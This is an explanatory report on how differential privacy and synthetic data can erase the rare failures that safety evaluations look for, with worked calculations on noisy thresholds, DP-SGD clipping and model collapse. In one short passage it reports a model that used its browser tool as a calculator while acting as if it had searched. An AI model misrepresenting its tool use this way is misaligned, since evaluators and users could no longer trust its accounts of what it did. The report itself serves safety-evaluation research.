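# Do privacy-preserving training and synthetic data erase the rare behaviors that safety evaluations need?

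## Why safety evaluations depend on rare cases, and how private and synthetic data are made

Differential privacy and synthetic data are two ways to learn from personal data without exposing the people it came from. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result. Synthetic data consists of records that a model produces to replace real ones. Both can preserve a dataset's averages while losing the records that resemble few others. Developers and outside researchers run safety evaluations to test whether an AI system will do something harmful. Losing unusual records matters for these tests because many of the harms they are meant to detect are rare.

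Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced disallowed self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies. If a synthetic copy of 100,000 of those replies left out only the roughly four failures, the share of coding questions, the mix of languages and every other percentage in the data would move by at most about 0.004 of a percentage point. The copy would pass any ordinary quality check, but an evaluator who searched it for self-harm failures would find none. Small samples can also miss these failures, even without any privacy method. At this rate, a random sample of 10,000 replies has about a 69 percent chance of containing none.

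### What counts as rare

Much of the public evidence on chatbot use comes from two datasets. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 on a free website where people try out and compare chatbots. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. Neither dataset is representative of ordinary use. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that LMSYS-Chat-1M has many adversarial and explicit prompts because its users came to probe models. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later and larger WildChat release with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat leans heavily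 toward power users and templated prompts that look scripted.

"Rare" can mean several things in conversation data. One is a rare input, a request that people seldom make. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 863 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M for self-harm. Zheng and colleagues think the tool misses a lot, so the true number is probably higher.

A rare behavior on ordinary inputs is harder to look for, because nothing in the request suggests that it will occur. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A list of dangerous prompts would be a poor way to find this behavior, so someone has to look through a lot of ordinary traffic.

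Small subgroups, parts of the data that share a feature such as a language, are another kind of rarity. A subgroup can be a small share of a dataset and still contain many examples. German makes up 1.3 percent of the turns in WildChat, which is about 34,000 turns, most of them presumably routine. Far fewer examples remain when kinds of rarity overlap. German accounts for about 1.5 percent of turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and if its German speakers raise self-harm as often as everyone else, the million conversations contain only about 13 flagged self-harm cases in German.

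Researchers call these rare inputs and behaviors the tail of a distribution. For privacy methods, a percentage is less informative than the support count, the number of independent records that contain a given fact or pattern. In *ContinuousBench*, a benchmark for private synthetic text, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) separate facts that appear in a single record from facts that appear in about 200. They argue that DP should suppress the single-record facts, and that a method that loses the facts found in about 200 records has failed to preserve the data. Whether a method should suppress or preserve a safety failure can therefore depend on how much data there is. At a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, a million replies contain about 37 examples and ten million contain about 370.

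Researchers also remove rare cases on purpose, often for good reasons. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) studies problems in everyday WildChat conversations. It excludes chats that ended in an immediate refusal (the model declining to do what was asked) and those tagged as adversarial or explicit, then draws a sample of 100,000 from the rest. That is sensible for its question, but anyone who reused the sample to study refusals would miss the most obvious ones.

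### The differential privacy guarantee

DP is a property of a procedure, not of a dataset. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a training run. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them has one extra record, and let S be any set of possible outcomes. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

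Either dataset can be D, so the bound works in both directions. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. The presence of one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey written mostly by Google researchers, calls values under 1 strong and values under 10 reasonable. Near 10, the formula alone guarantees little. Practitioners rely on the bound describing the worst case, an attacker who may already know every other record, and they add audits with more realistic attacks.

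Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where the ratio bound fails. It must be smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a procedure that picked one record at random and published it in full could satisfy the privacy definition. Ponomareva and colleagues give 1/n^1.1 as a typical choice for n records, or about 0.00000025 for a million records.

The privacy unit is what counts as one record. It can be a passage of text, a conversation, or everything one user ever wrote, and the choice affects how many records support a rare pattern. Zhao and colleagues found 274 occurrences in WildChat of one jailbreak prompt (a text written to get around a model's safety training), from only 45 users. The prompt's support count is therefore 274 if each occurrence is a record, but 45 if each user is. Treating each user as one record protects people better but leaves the pattern with about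 a sixth of the support.

DP is also convenient for data release because anything computed from the output of a DP procedure, without going back to the original data, keeps the same guarantee. A developer can train one private model and then sample from it or build on it indefinitely with no further loss of privacy.

### One step of private training

The standard way to train a neural network under DP is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training works with gradients: for each example, the gradient gives the direction and distance in which to move the model's weights to reduce its error on that example. The training program averages the gradients over a batch of examples and takes a small step. DP-SGD changes this in two places. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, put one step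 in a single formula, which in slightly rearranged form is

θ_new = θ − η · (1/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

Here θ is the model's weights, η is the learning rate and B is the expected batch size. The program draws a random batch and computes the gradient gᵢ of each example separately. It then clips the gradients, scaling any that are longer than a fixed limit C down to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to a tenth of its size and keeps its direction, while one of length 0.5 stays the same. The program sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, where σ is a setting called the noise multiplier. Finally, it divides by B and updates the weights.

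Clipping must come before the noise, because noise of a fixed size can only hide a contribution whose maximum size is known. Each training step loses some privacy, and a separate calculation adds up the losses over the whole run to give the final ε and δ. Clipping and noise most affect records with few others like them, since hardly any other gradients point in a similar direction. A scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, makes the related point that under DP in general, small groups stand out more, so protecting them may take more noise.

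*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google language model whose entire initial training used DP. The run took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 text sequences in each batch and a noise multiplier of 0.61, and ended with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit was a sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Some documents were repeated up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate record, so a repeated document gets weaker protection than the stated ε and δ suggest.

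### Three ways to make synthetic data, and what de-identification does instead

The simplest way to imitate a dataset is to train or fine-tune a generative model on the real records and sample new ones from it. The result is fitted synthetic data. Being synthetic doesn't make this data private. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that generative models can memorize training examples and reproduce them almost word for word.

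Developers can get a privacy guarantee by training the generator with DP. For text, they often fine-tune a pretrained language model with DP-SGD and then sample from it, and the guarantee covers every sample. Other methods leave the generator's weights unchanged and add the privacy protection during generation. Buyers can't tell from a product's label whether it has a DP guarantee. According to *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), half of the leading synthetic data vendors reportedly offer generators with DP. The paper also discusses a common alternative, scoring how closely synthetic records resemble real ones, which isn't based on a formal definition of privacy.

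Synthetic data can also be made by asking a general-purpose model for specified cases, such as fifty messages in German from a user who hints at self-harm. This doesn't require private records, and it can produce as many rare cases as anyone wants. However, it doesn't show how often those cases occur, and it misses cases that nobody thought to request. A fitted generator, by contrast, has to learn rare cases from the few examples in its training data.

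De-identification is another kind of protection, which removes identifying details such as names and account links from real conversations. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details from WildChat, and they replaced IP addresses with scrambled codes. They acknowledge that researchers could still link conversations from the same user. De-identification doesn't limit how much a record can influence a model trained on it, and an attacker can sometimes work out who wrote a text by matching it with other sources. Its advantage for safety evaluators is that it can keep unusual conversations in the data. But Zheng and colleagues tried to remove whole conversations that contained personal information, and users in distress may be more likely than most to include some.

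### Where these methods enter a safety evaluation

The model under test may have been trained with differential privacy (DP) or on synthetic data. VaultGemma was trained with DP from the first step. Applying DP only when fine-tuning an existing model takes less compute, but it leaves the original training data unprotected.

Privacy-preserving training can also affect an evaluation through the classifier that judges the model's outputs. Evaluations generate far more text than people can read, so a second model labels it. Zheng and colleagues trained such a moderation model on LMSYS-Chat-1M, using the top thousand flagged messages in each of five harm categories. For self-harm, those messages had to come from the 863 flagged conversations. A developer whose flagged messages are too sensitive to use directly could train the classifier with DP-SGD, as Zhang and colleagues did with text and image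 classifiers on standard datasets.

Private or synthetic data can also enter a safety evaluation through its test prompts. Williams and colleagues took de-identified conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Zheng and colleagues built a small safety benchmark from 50 jailbreak conversations. Outside researchers rarely get access to a company's logs, so a differentially private synthetic copy looks like an attractive substitute. Ponomareva and colleagues list model evaluation among the uses of such data.

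Finally, evaluators get their ideas about what to test from usage summaries. Anthropic's Clio clusters chatbot conversations by topic and publishes descriptions of the large clusters, with privacy protections that rely on instructions to a language model. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a version with a formal DP guarantee, which adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold. Both systems leave out small clusters by design.

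The effect of losing a rare case depends on where it is lost. If it disappears from the model's own training data, the model changes and may never learn a rarely needed refusal or pick up a rare bad habit. If it disappears from the classifier's training data, the prompts or the summaries, the model behaves as before, but evaluators no longer see the rare behavior.

This leaves three questions. The first is whether a model still refuses a dangerous request when its training data held only a few examples of that refusal and the training was private or the data synthetic. The second is whether the model stays well calibrated on unusual inputs, so that, for example, 80 percent of the answers to which it assigns 80 percent confidence are correct. The third is whether evaluators who work with private or synthetic material would notice a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause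 severe harm, such as helping with a serious cyberattack. Detection is already hard with real logs. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss.

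## What differential privacy guarantees about rare records

DP is defined in terms of datasets that differ by one record. Rare failures usually come in small groups, such as the roughly four self-harm replies in 100,000, so an evaluator needs to know how much influence several records can have together.

### From one record to a group

Take a dataset D and remove k records from it one at a time to get D′. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ. Chaining the k steps together gives

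Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

So over k changes, ε grows to kε, and δ grows faster than k because each factor of e^ε multiplies the δ from later steps. *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms* (2021) states the bound in this form. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) adds that replacing one person's data with another's counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

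If a procedure would never output some pattern without the k records that contain it, the first term is zero and the second term alone limits the chance that the pattern appears. With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, that chance is at most one in a million for a single record, 86 in a million for five records, 1.3 percent for ten and 70 percent for 14. At 15 records the formula gives a number above 1, so it no longer limits the chance. DP therefore requires that a pattern held by one person almost never appear in the output, but allows a pattern held by hundreds to appear every time. The bound only sets a maximum, so it doesn't guarantee that the more common pattern will appear.

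### How a noisy count treats a rare category

Suppose a company wants to publish the categories of request in its chat logs, with a count for each, and each person contributes to only one category. Adding noise to the counts isn't enough, because the list of categories can itself reveal that someone's data was included. Ted's blog post *Almost differential privacy* gives the example of a survey on favorite colors in which one person answers "ultramarine". If the published table has a row for ultramarine, it reveals that this person took part, whatever number appears in the row.

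Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2009), in *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately*, dealt with this problem for search logs. Their method adds random noise to each count and publishes a category only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold K. The noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which exceeds a positive number t with probability ½ · e^(−εt). A category with only one person in it must pass with probability at most δ. Setting ½ · e^(−ε(K−1)) equal to δ gives

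K = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, K is about 14.1. Privacy depends on the noise. A fixed cutoff without noise, such as publishing every query with more than 100 uses, fails DP because one extra person can push a category past the cutoff.

Harrison and Manurangsi (2026), in *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy*, calculate how much a better rule could improve on this one. The best rule never releases an empty category, and it raises the probability of release with each additional person as much as the guarantee permits. For ordinary (ε, δ)-DP, with the same settings as above, the two rules compare as follows.

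| People in the category | Chance of release with the noisy count | Chance of release with the best rule DP allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 135,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 10 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 14 | 44% | 70% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 30 | almost certain | almost certain |

The best rule helps a little near the threshold, but it can't reliably preserve a category with five people. For categories of up to 14 people, its probabilities equal the maximum that the group bound allows.

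The floor is a number of people rather than a share of the data. A category with thirty people in a million almost always gets through, while one with three people in a thousand almost never does, even though it is a hundred times as common. Dataset size matters only because developers choose a smaller δ for larger datasets, and the effect is small. With the typical δ for a million records, K is about 15.5, and for a billion it is about 23. The choice of ε has much more effect. At ε = 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, K is about 132.

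Collecting data for longer is therefore one way to save rare cases. When Korolova and colleagues ran their method on a year of logs from a major search engine instead of a day, it released 184 times as many distinct queries. But the share of distinct queries released hardly changed, because new rare queries kept arriving. In a one-week log, the method released at most 0.75 percent of distinct queries. These accounted for roughly 10 to 35 percent of all searches, so most searches used queries that the method withheld.

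Real systems often have higher thresholds than the simple example. If each person can contribute several records, the noise has to hide all of them. At ε = 2.3 and δ = one in 100,000, Korolova and colleagues needed a threshold of 5.7 with one query per person and 140 with twenty. *DPSQL+* (2026), a software library for private database queries, requires a minimum true count as well as a minimum noisy count. Liu and colleagues use a noisy threshold in Urania, the private system for summarizing chatbot use.

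Checking for many patterns at once also takes more records. Takahashi and Hiraoka (2026), in *PrivCert*, study private reports meant to release a statement only if enough records support it. Suppose a report may release an unsupported statement at most 5 percent of the time. For one statement at ε = 1, any method with pure DP (δ = 0) needs at least three supporting records beyond the largest unsupported count to release it half the time. If 100 statements share that same ε, the paper's Laplace method needs about 460 records beyond the reporting threshold to release each supported statement 95 percent of the time. Takahashi and Hiraoka prove that in the worst case this margin must grow in proportion to the number of statements, which is a problem for an evaluator with a long list of suspected failures.

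### Why private training needs more records than a count

Publishing a count with differential privacy adds noise to a single number, which someone chose in advance to measure. DP-SGD instead adds noise to every weight in the model, with no information about which weights matter for a rare pattern. Clipping and the limited number of training steps make rare patterns even harder to learn.

In a toy example, a training set has 99,900 common records and 100 rare ones, so a batch of about 1,000 contains roughly 999 common records and one rare one. The model already handles common records fairly well, so their gradients have length 0.5. It gets the rare ones badly wrong, so theirs have length 10. For simplicity, the common gradients all point in one direction, and the rare gradients all point in another, perpendicular to it.

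Without differential privacy, one batch pulls the weights by about 500 units in the common direction and 10 in the rare direction. A clipping limit of 1 leaves the common gradients unchanged but shrinks the rare one from 10 to 1. A noise multiplier of 1 then adds a random push of about 1 unit in every direction. The common signal is still about 500 times as large as the noise, but the rare signal is about the same size as the noise.

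Repetition helps because the signal adds up over many steps while the noise partly cancels. If the gradients stay the same, 100 steps give a rare signal of 100 against noise of about 10, which is enough to learn from. If the rare group is one tenth the size, with only 10 records, one turns up only every tenth batch, and after 100 steps the signal and the noise are both about 10. Restoring the earlier ratio takes 10,000 steps, a hundred times as many, with a signal of 1,000 against noise of 100. But each step uses up some privacy, so a longer run at the same ε needs more noise in every step.

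The toy example follows only two directions, and a real model has far more. For the one-billion-parameter *VaultGemma*, a noise multiplier of 0.61 makes the total length of each step's noise about 19,000 times the most that any one sequence can contribute. Most of this noise points in directions that hardly matter for a given input, so a rare signal isn't 19,000 times too weak. The noise still disturbs the whole model, but large batches and small steps limit the disturbance. Small steps also slow the learning of anything the model still gets badly wrong.

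Theoretical results are consistent with this. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) derives error bounds for DP-SGD in which the noise term for tail data grows with the dimension, while the matching term for the overall distribution does not. These are upper bounds, so they show where errors could grow but don't measure them. According to *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026), the accuracy lost to privacy scales with d/(εn), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of records. A subgroup that makes up 1 percent of the data has only 0.01n records to offset the noise. These formulas don't give the number of examples a language model needs in practice, which has to come from experiments such as ContinuousBench.

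### Why accuracy can require memorization

Better engineering could reduce some of the damage from clipping and noise, but Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that part of it would remain under any private method. Feldman models data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photos of one bird species from one angle. In long-tailed data, many subpopulations appear in the training set exactly once.

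A learning algorithm can't determine from a single example whether more of its kind will follow. The example may be an outlier that will almost never occur again, so memorizing it wouldn't improve accuracy. Or it may come from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of the data, where n is the size of the training set. There are many such subpopulations, and together they affect accuracy. Since the algorithm can't distinguish the two cases, the most accurate strategy is to memorize both kinds of example.

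Feldman defines memorization of an example as the probability that the model predicts its recorded label when the example is in the training set, minus the same probability when it is left out. Failing to memorize can substantially increase error. Feldman's main numerical case has 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, with the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation proportional to 1/i. About 17 percent of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error is about 15 percent, and a learner that fails to fit those single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

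DP limits how much a model can memorize any one example. Suppose an example has one of ten equally likely labels, and nothing else in the data hints at which. A model trained without the example guesses the label correctly 10 percent of the time. Under DP, training on the example can raise that to at most e^ε times 10 percent, plus δ. If δ is negligible, the limit is about 11 percent at ε = 0.1 and 27 percent at ε = 1, and it reaches 100 percent at about ε = 2.3. Many practical systems use a larger ε, so this limit alone does not imply that they will fail on single examples.

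The same theory explains why privacy can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Feldman compares groups that each have ten classes and limits memorization to one half, which in this setting raises error as much as DP at ε ≈ 1.8. The limit adds 1.5 percentage points of error for a group with 50,000 examples from 5,000 subpopulations. It adds 3.5 points for a group with only 10,000 examples from 5,000 subpopulations, and 3.1 points for a group with 50,000 examples from 25,000 subpopulations. So even a large group can lose a lot of accuracy if it is varied enough, which may well be true of harmful requests.

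The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear how far results from theoretical settings in which memorization is necessary apply to ordinary datasets. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of features. If so, limiting memorization could also hurt performance on inputs that are not in the training data.

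### Accuracy, privacy and small groups

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, build on Feldman's model to show that a learner may not be able to be private, accurate overall and accurate on small groups at the same time. In their setup, a fixed number of large subpopulations make up most of the data. The rest comes from N small subpopulations, and N grows in proportion to the size of the training set, so each small subpopulation still has few examples when there is more data.

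Their first theorem assumes that ε is below 1.11, that δ is below 0.01 and that the learner makes no mistakes on any subpopulation that appears more than once. Under these conditions, there are data distributions on which the overall error is below 2.5 percent but the error on the small subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher than that. An evaluator who looked only at average accuracy would miss this gap. The theorem doesn't show that typical datasets follow such distributions.

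A second theorem covers learners that are accurate only on subpopulations with many examples. It assumes that one subpopulation's label gives no information about another's. The theorem relies on a lemma about subpopulations with fewer than about (ln 2)/ε examples. If two labels are equally likely and δ is small enough, any private learner gets such a subpopulation wrong more than one time in six. The lemma applies to subpopulations with fewer than six examples at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 1 the cutoff falls below one example, so it doesn't apply to any subpopulation in the training set.

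Sanyal and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a simple private learner. It flips each yes-or-no label with probability 0.475 and then takes a majority vote within each subpopulation, which satisfies DP with ε = 0.1. If a subpopulation has three examples, the vote is wrong about 46 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. With more than 6,000 examples, it is wrong at most 5 percent of the time. The 6,000 figure applies to this crude method, not to DP in general.

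Extremely strict privacy can restore fairness at the expense of overall accuracy. Their third theorem shows that the learner then starts to fail on the large subpopulations too, which can shrink the gap between groups. In their experiments on artificial data, overall accuracy was only about 60 percent at the smallest values of ε, and there was little difference between the groups. As they relaxed the privacy, the large groups improved first and the gap widened. Once overall accuracy had reached about 80 percent, relaxing the privacy further narrowed the gap again.

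### How far the theory reaches

The theory's weakest assumption for refusals is that nothing else in the data reveals a rare example's label, which is what makes the example valuable. A language model that has seen thousands of refusals of ordinary weapons requests may well refuse an unusual variant it has never seen. Losing the influence of the one record that contains this variant would then do little harm. The theory is more worrying when the right response differs from what similar requests suggest, for example when a question looks like routine chemistry but one detail makes it dangerous.

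Group size also explains only part of the accuracy loss. Sanyal and colleagues used two different sets of attributes to divide CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, into small subpopulations. Subpopulation sizes were very similar across the two divisions, but private training opened a large accuracy gap for the small subpopulations in only one of them.

The privacy unit also matters, because one person can contribute many records. The PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* points out that in a website's access log, noise that hides a single row doesn't hide a visitor with many rows. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes how to use the group bound to convert a guarantee for single texts into one for users who contribute at most k texts each. The choice of unit can decide whether a pattern survives. The WildChat jailbreak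 prompt with 274 occurrences from 45 users would clear the noisy-count threshold of 14 whether the count is of occurrences or users. At ε = 0.1, where the threshold is about 132, it would pass if occurrences were counted but almost certainly fail if users were counted.

DP also places no limit on what a model learned from data outside the guarantee. Kerrigan, Slack and Tuyls (2020), in *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training*, trained a base model on public text without privacy and then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD, whereas VaultGemma has no base trained without privacy. If a base model trained without privacy already refuses a certain request, the group bound gives no reason to expect that refusal to disappear during private fine-tuning. The noise and the new data may still weaken it, as any fine-tuning might.

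Differential privacy limits how much a record can influence a model, but it doesn't predict how the model will behave. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) describes privacy by how hard it is to tell two bell curves apart, which suits the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD. If adding or removing one record separates the curves by μ standard deviations, then k records can separate them by up to kμ, and in general this bound can't be improved. When μ = 0.5 (ε of about 2.25 at a δ of one in a million), an ideal observer guessing whether one particular record was in the training data would be right at most 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For ten records that were either all in or all out, the limit rises to about 99 percent. But the observer can use any trace in the weights, including one that may have no effect on what the model writes. For example, the weights could contain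 clear statistical evidence of ten refusals in the training data, and the model could still answer the next request of the same kind.

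## What happens to rare cases when a model is trained on generated data

Synthetic data can lose rare cases even without a privacy mechanism. A generator learns from a finite sample and produces another, and each step can leave out rare cases.

### How sampling loses a rare case

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a certain failure, and a developer collects 10,000 conversations at random. The chance that none of them contains the failure is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent. A model that perfectly matched a sample without the failure would never produce it.

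Suppose the developer draws 10,000 synthetic conversations from the model, fits a new model to those alone, and repeats the process. Once a sample contains no example of the failure, no later sample will contain one either. After ten rounds of sampling, the failure is gone in about 84 percent of runs.

The failure's expected frequency is still exactly 1 in 10,000, because a random sample matches its source on average and each model copies the frequencies in its sample. In the 16 percent of runs where the failure survives, its frequency averages about 6 in 10,000, which balances the runs that lost it. Common categories barely change. One that makes up half of all conversations would typically drift by about 1.6 percentage points over the ten rounds. A developer with a single run would most likely see the usual mix of topics and no failures.

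Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, give a formula for this process. If the first sample contains λ cases on average, the probability that they are gone after k rounds is very close to

e^(−λ·g_k), where g_1 = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − e^(−g_k)

At the rate that Williams and colleagues found for self-harm failures, 3.7 per 100,000 replies, the formula gives these chances of losing every example:

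| Replies in each round | Expected failures in the first sample | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 10 rounds | Lost after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 69% | 94% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 3.7 | 2.5% | 53% | 93% |
| 1 million | 37 | almost never | 0.2% | 49% |
| 10 million | 370 | almost never | almost never | 0.07% |

The number of training rounds a case survives grows roughly in proportion to its original count. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a fairly frequent word takes a very long time to disappear. They tested their formula on simple word-sequence models of Wikipedia text, generating a million tokens per round, and it predicted the surviving share of the vocabulary well.

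A larger synthetic sample helps only if the rare case was in the generator's training data. If the original 10,000 conversations contain one failure, drawing 100,000 synthetic conversations instead of 10,000 cuts the chance of missing it from 37 percent to about 0.005 percent. But all the synthetic examples of the failure would derive from one person's conversation, and a generator that copied it faithfully would be a privacy problem.

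### Other losses within a single round

Generators don't match their training data perfectly. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) lists two sources of error besides finite samples. A model may be too simple for the data, as when a single bell curve has to represent two separate peaks. The training procedure may also be biased toward some solutions, whatever the data. These errors would remain even with unlimited data, and they can make a model produce things that never occur in reality.

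The settings used to generate text can also remove rare cases. Temperature controls how strongly the generator favors likely words. At a temperature of 1, it uses the model's own probabilities, and lower values push the output toward the most likely choice. If a model would begin its reply to some request with a refusal 1 percent of the time and with an answer the other 99 percent, lowering the temperature to 0.3 cuts the refusal's share to about one in 4.5 million. Another common setting keeps only the most likely next words, up to a total probability of perhaps 95 percent, and would drop this refusal entirely.

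Experiments with repeated training show the same tendency. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that when each model was trained only on its predecessor's output, error rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that keeping only the samples to which a model assigned the highest probability made a series of models collapse, while keeping a random half had no effect. A quality filter that favors typical text might therefore do more damage than discarding the same amount of data at random.

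### Model collapse in theory and in small tests

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint to describe the gradual decline of models trained on earlier models' output. They published their results in *Nature* in 2024. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tail of the data distribution, which contains the rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

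Their argument includes a proof about bell curves. If you fit a curve to a sample, draw a new sample of the same size from it, refit, and repeat, the curve's variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, as long as each refit uses only data drawn from the latest curve.

They also tested Meta's OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue each passage of the training set, and used the continuations to fine-tune the next model. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also produced strange passages that the first model would never have written. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every round, performance declined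 only slightly.

Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations and so suppresses unlikely text from the start. Their experiment therefore can't show how much damage ordinary sampling would have done.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified language model that stores a separate table of next-word frequencies for each context. If every round of training uses only synthetic data, the model eventually produces a single word in each context. The probability that a given word is the one that remains equals its original frequency in that context.

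They then train the model in each round on the same N real samples plus n samples from the latest model. They prove a limit on how far the word probabilities can drift from those of the first model, however many rounds follow. This limit guarantees a small drift only if n grows no faster than the logarithm of N, and they conclude that synthetic data should be a small part of the mixture.

That requirement is far stricter than necessary. With a million real samples and a vocabulary of 600 words, the formula guarantees that the probabilities change by less than 0.1 in total only if there are at most five synthetic samples. But synthetic samples that make up 5 percent of the mixture can't change the probabilities by more than 0.1 in total, whatever they contain, so about 52,000 would be acceptable. Every rare case in the real samples also stays in the training data. In a test with a small transformer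 trained on Shakespeare, Seddik and colleagues found that the models drifted further and further on synthetic data alone but stayed stable on a mixture.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about mixtures. They study linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d input features. In their setup, the synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule, so they have a systematic error that more data doesn't remove. With n examples in total, of which a share p is synthetic, the error on real data is roughly

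σ²·d/n + p²·c²

Here σ² is the amount of noise in the labels and c² measures how wrong the synthetic rule is. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error stops falling unless the synthetic share goes to zero. According to the paper, as little as 1 percent synthetic data can cause this.

The effect of 1 percent synthetic data can be tiny. If σ² and c² both equal 1, the second term is 0.0001, and it matches the first only once there are 10,000 examples per feature. At 10 percent, the two terms are equal at 100 examples per feature.

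In experiments with handwritten digits, the error leveled off as the theory predicts. With children's stories and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement, and Dohmatob and colleagues expect the improvement to level off eventually. They measured average error, so these results don't show whether rare inputs are affected more than common ones.

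### Replacing real data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that the worst results depend on discarding the real data after the first round. They trained a series of small language models, each from scratch, starting with simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous dataset, error on held-out stories rose from round to round. When they added the output to all the earlier data, error stayed level or fell. The larger dataset explains only part of the difference, because models trained on an equally large but fully synthetic dataset still got worse, though more slowly.

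Their theory for linear regression explains why. If each dataset replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the error from round i is diluted by i rounds of data and adds only 1/i² as much, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error. Ott's (2025) master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, extends this work with proofs that hold with probability 1 rather than on average. In the simple models it covers, collapse occurs unless the dataset grows fast enough or the developer keeps the old data.

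Accumulating data may not preserve the tail. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image generators on photos of celebrities. With accumulated data, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but seemed to lose details such as glasses and accessories. The photos with glasses were still in the training set, so their support count had not fallen, but they made up a smaller share of the set each round. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone.

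Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight. Three define it as a rise in average error on real data, whether catastrophic, of any size, or without limit. A fourth, studied by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) in *A Tale of Tails*, is a change in how quickly error falls as the dataset grows. The other four concern how the data is distributed: variety shrinks toward zero, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare real cases disappear, or invented cases appear.

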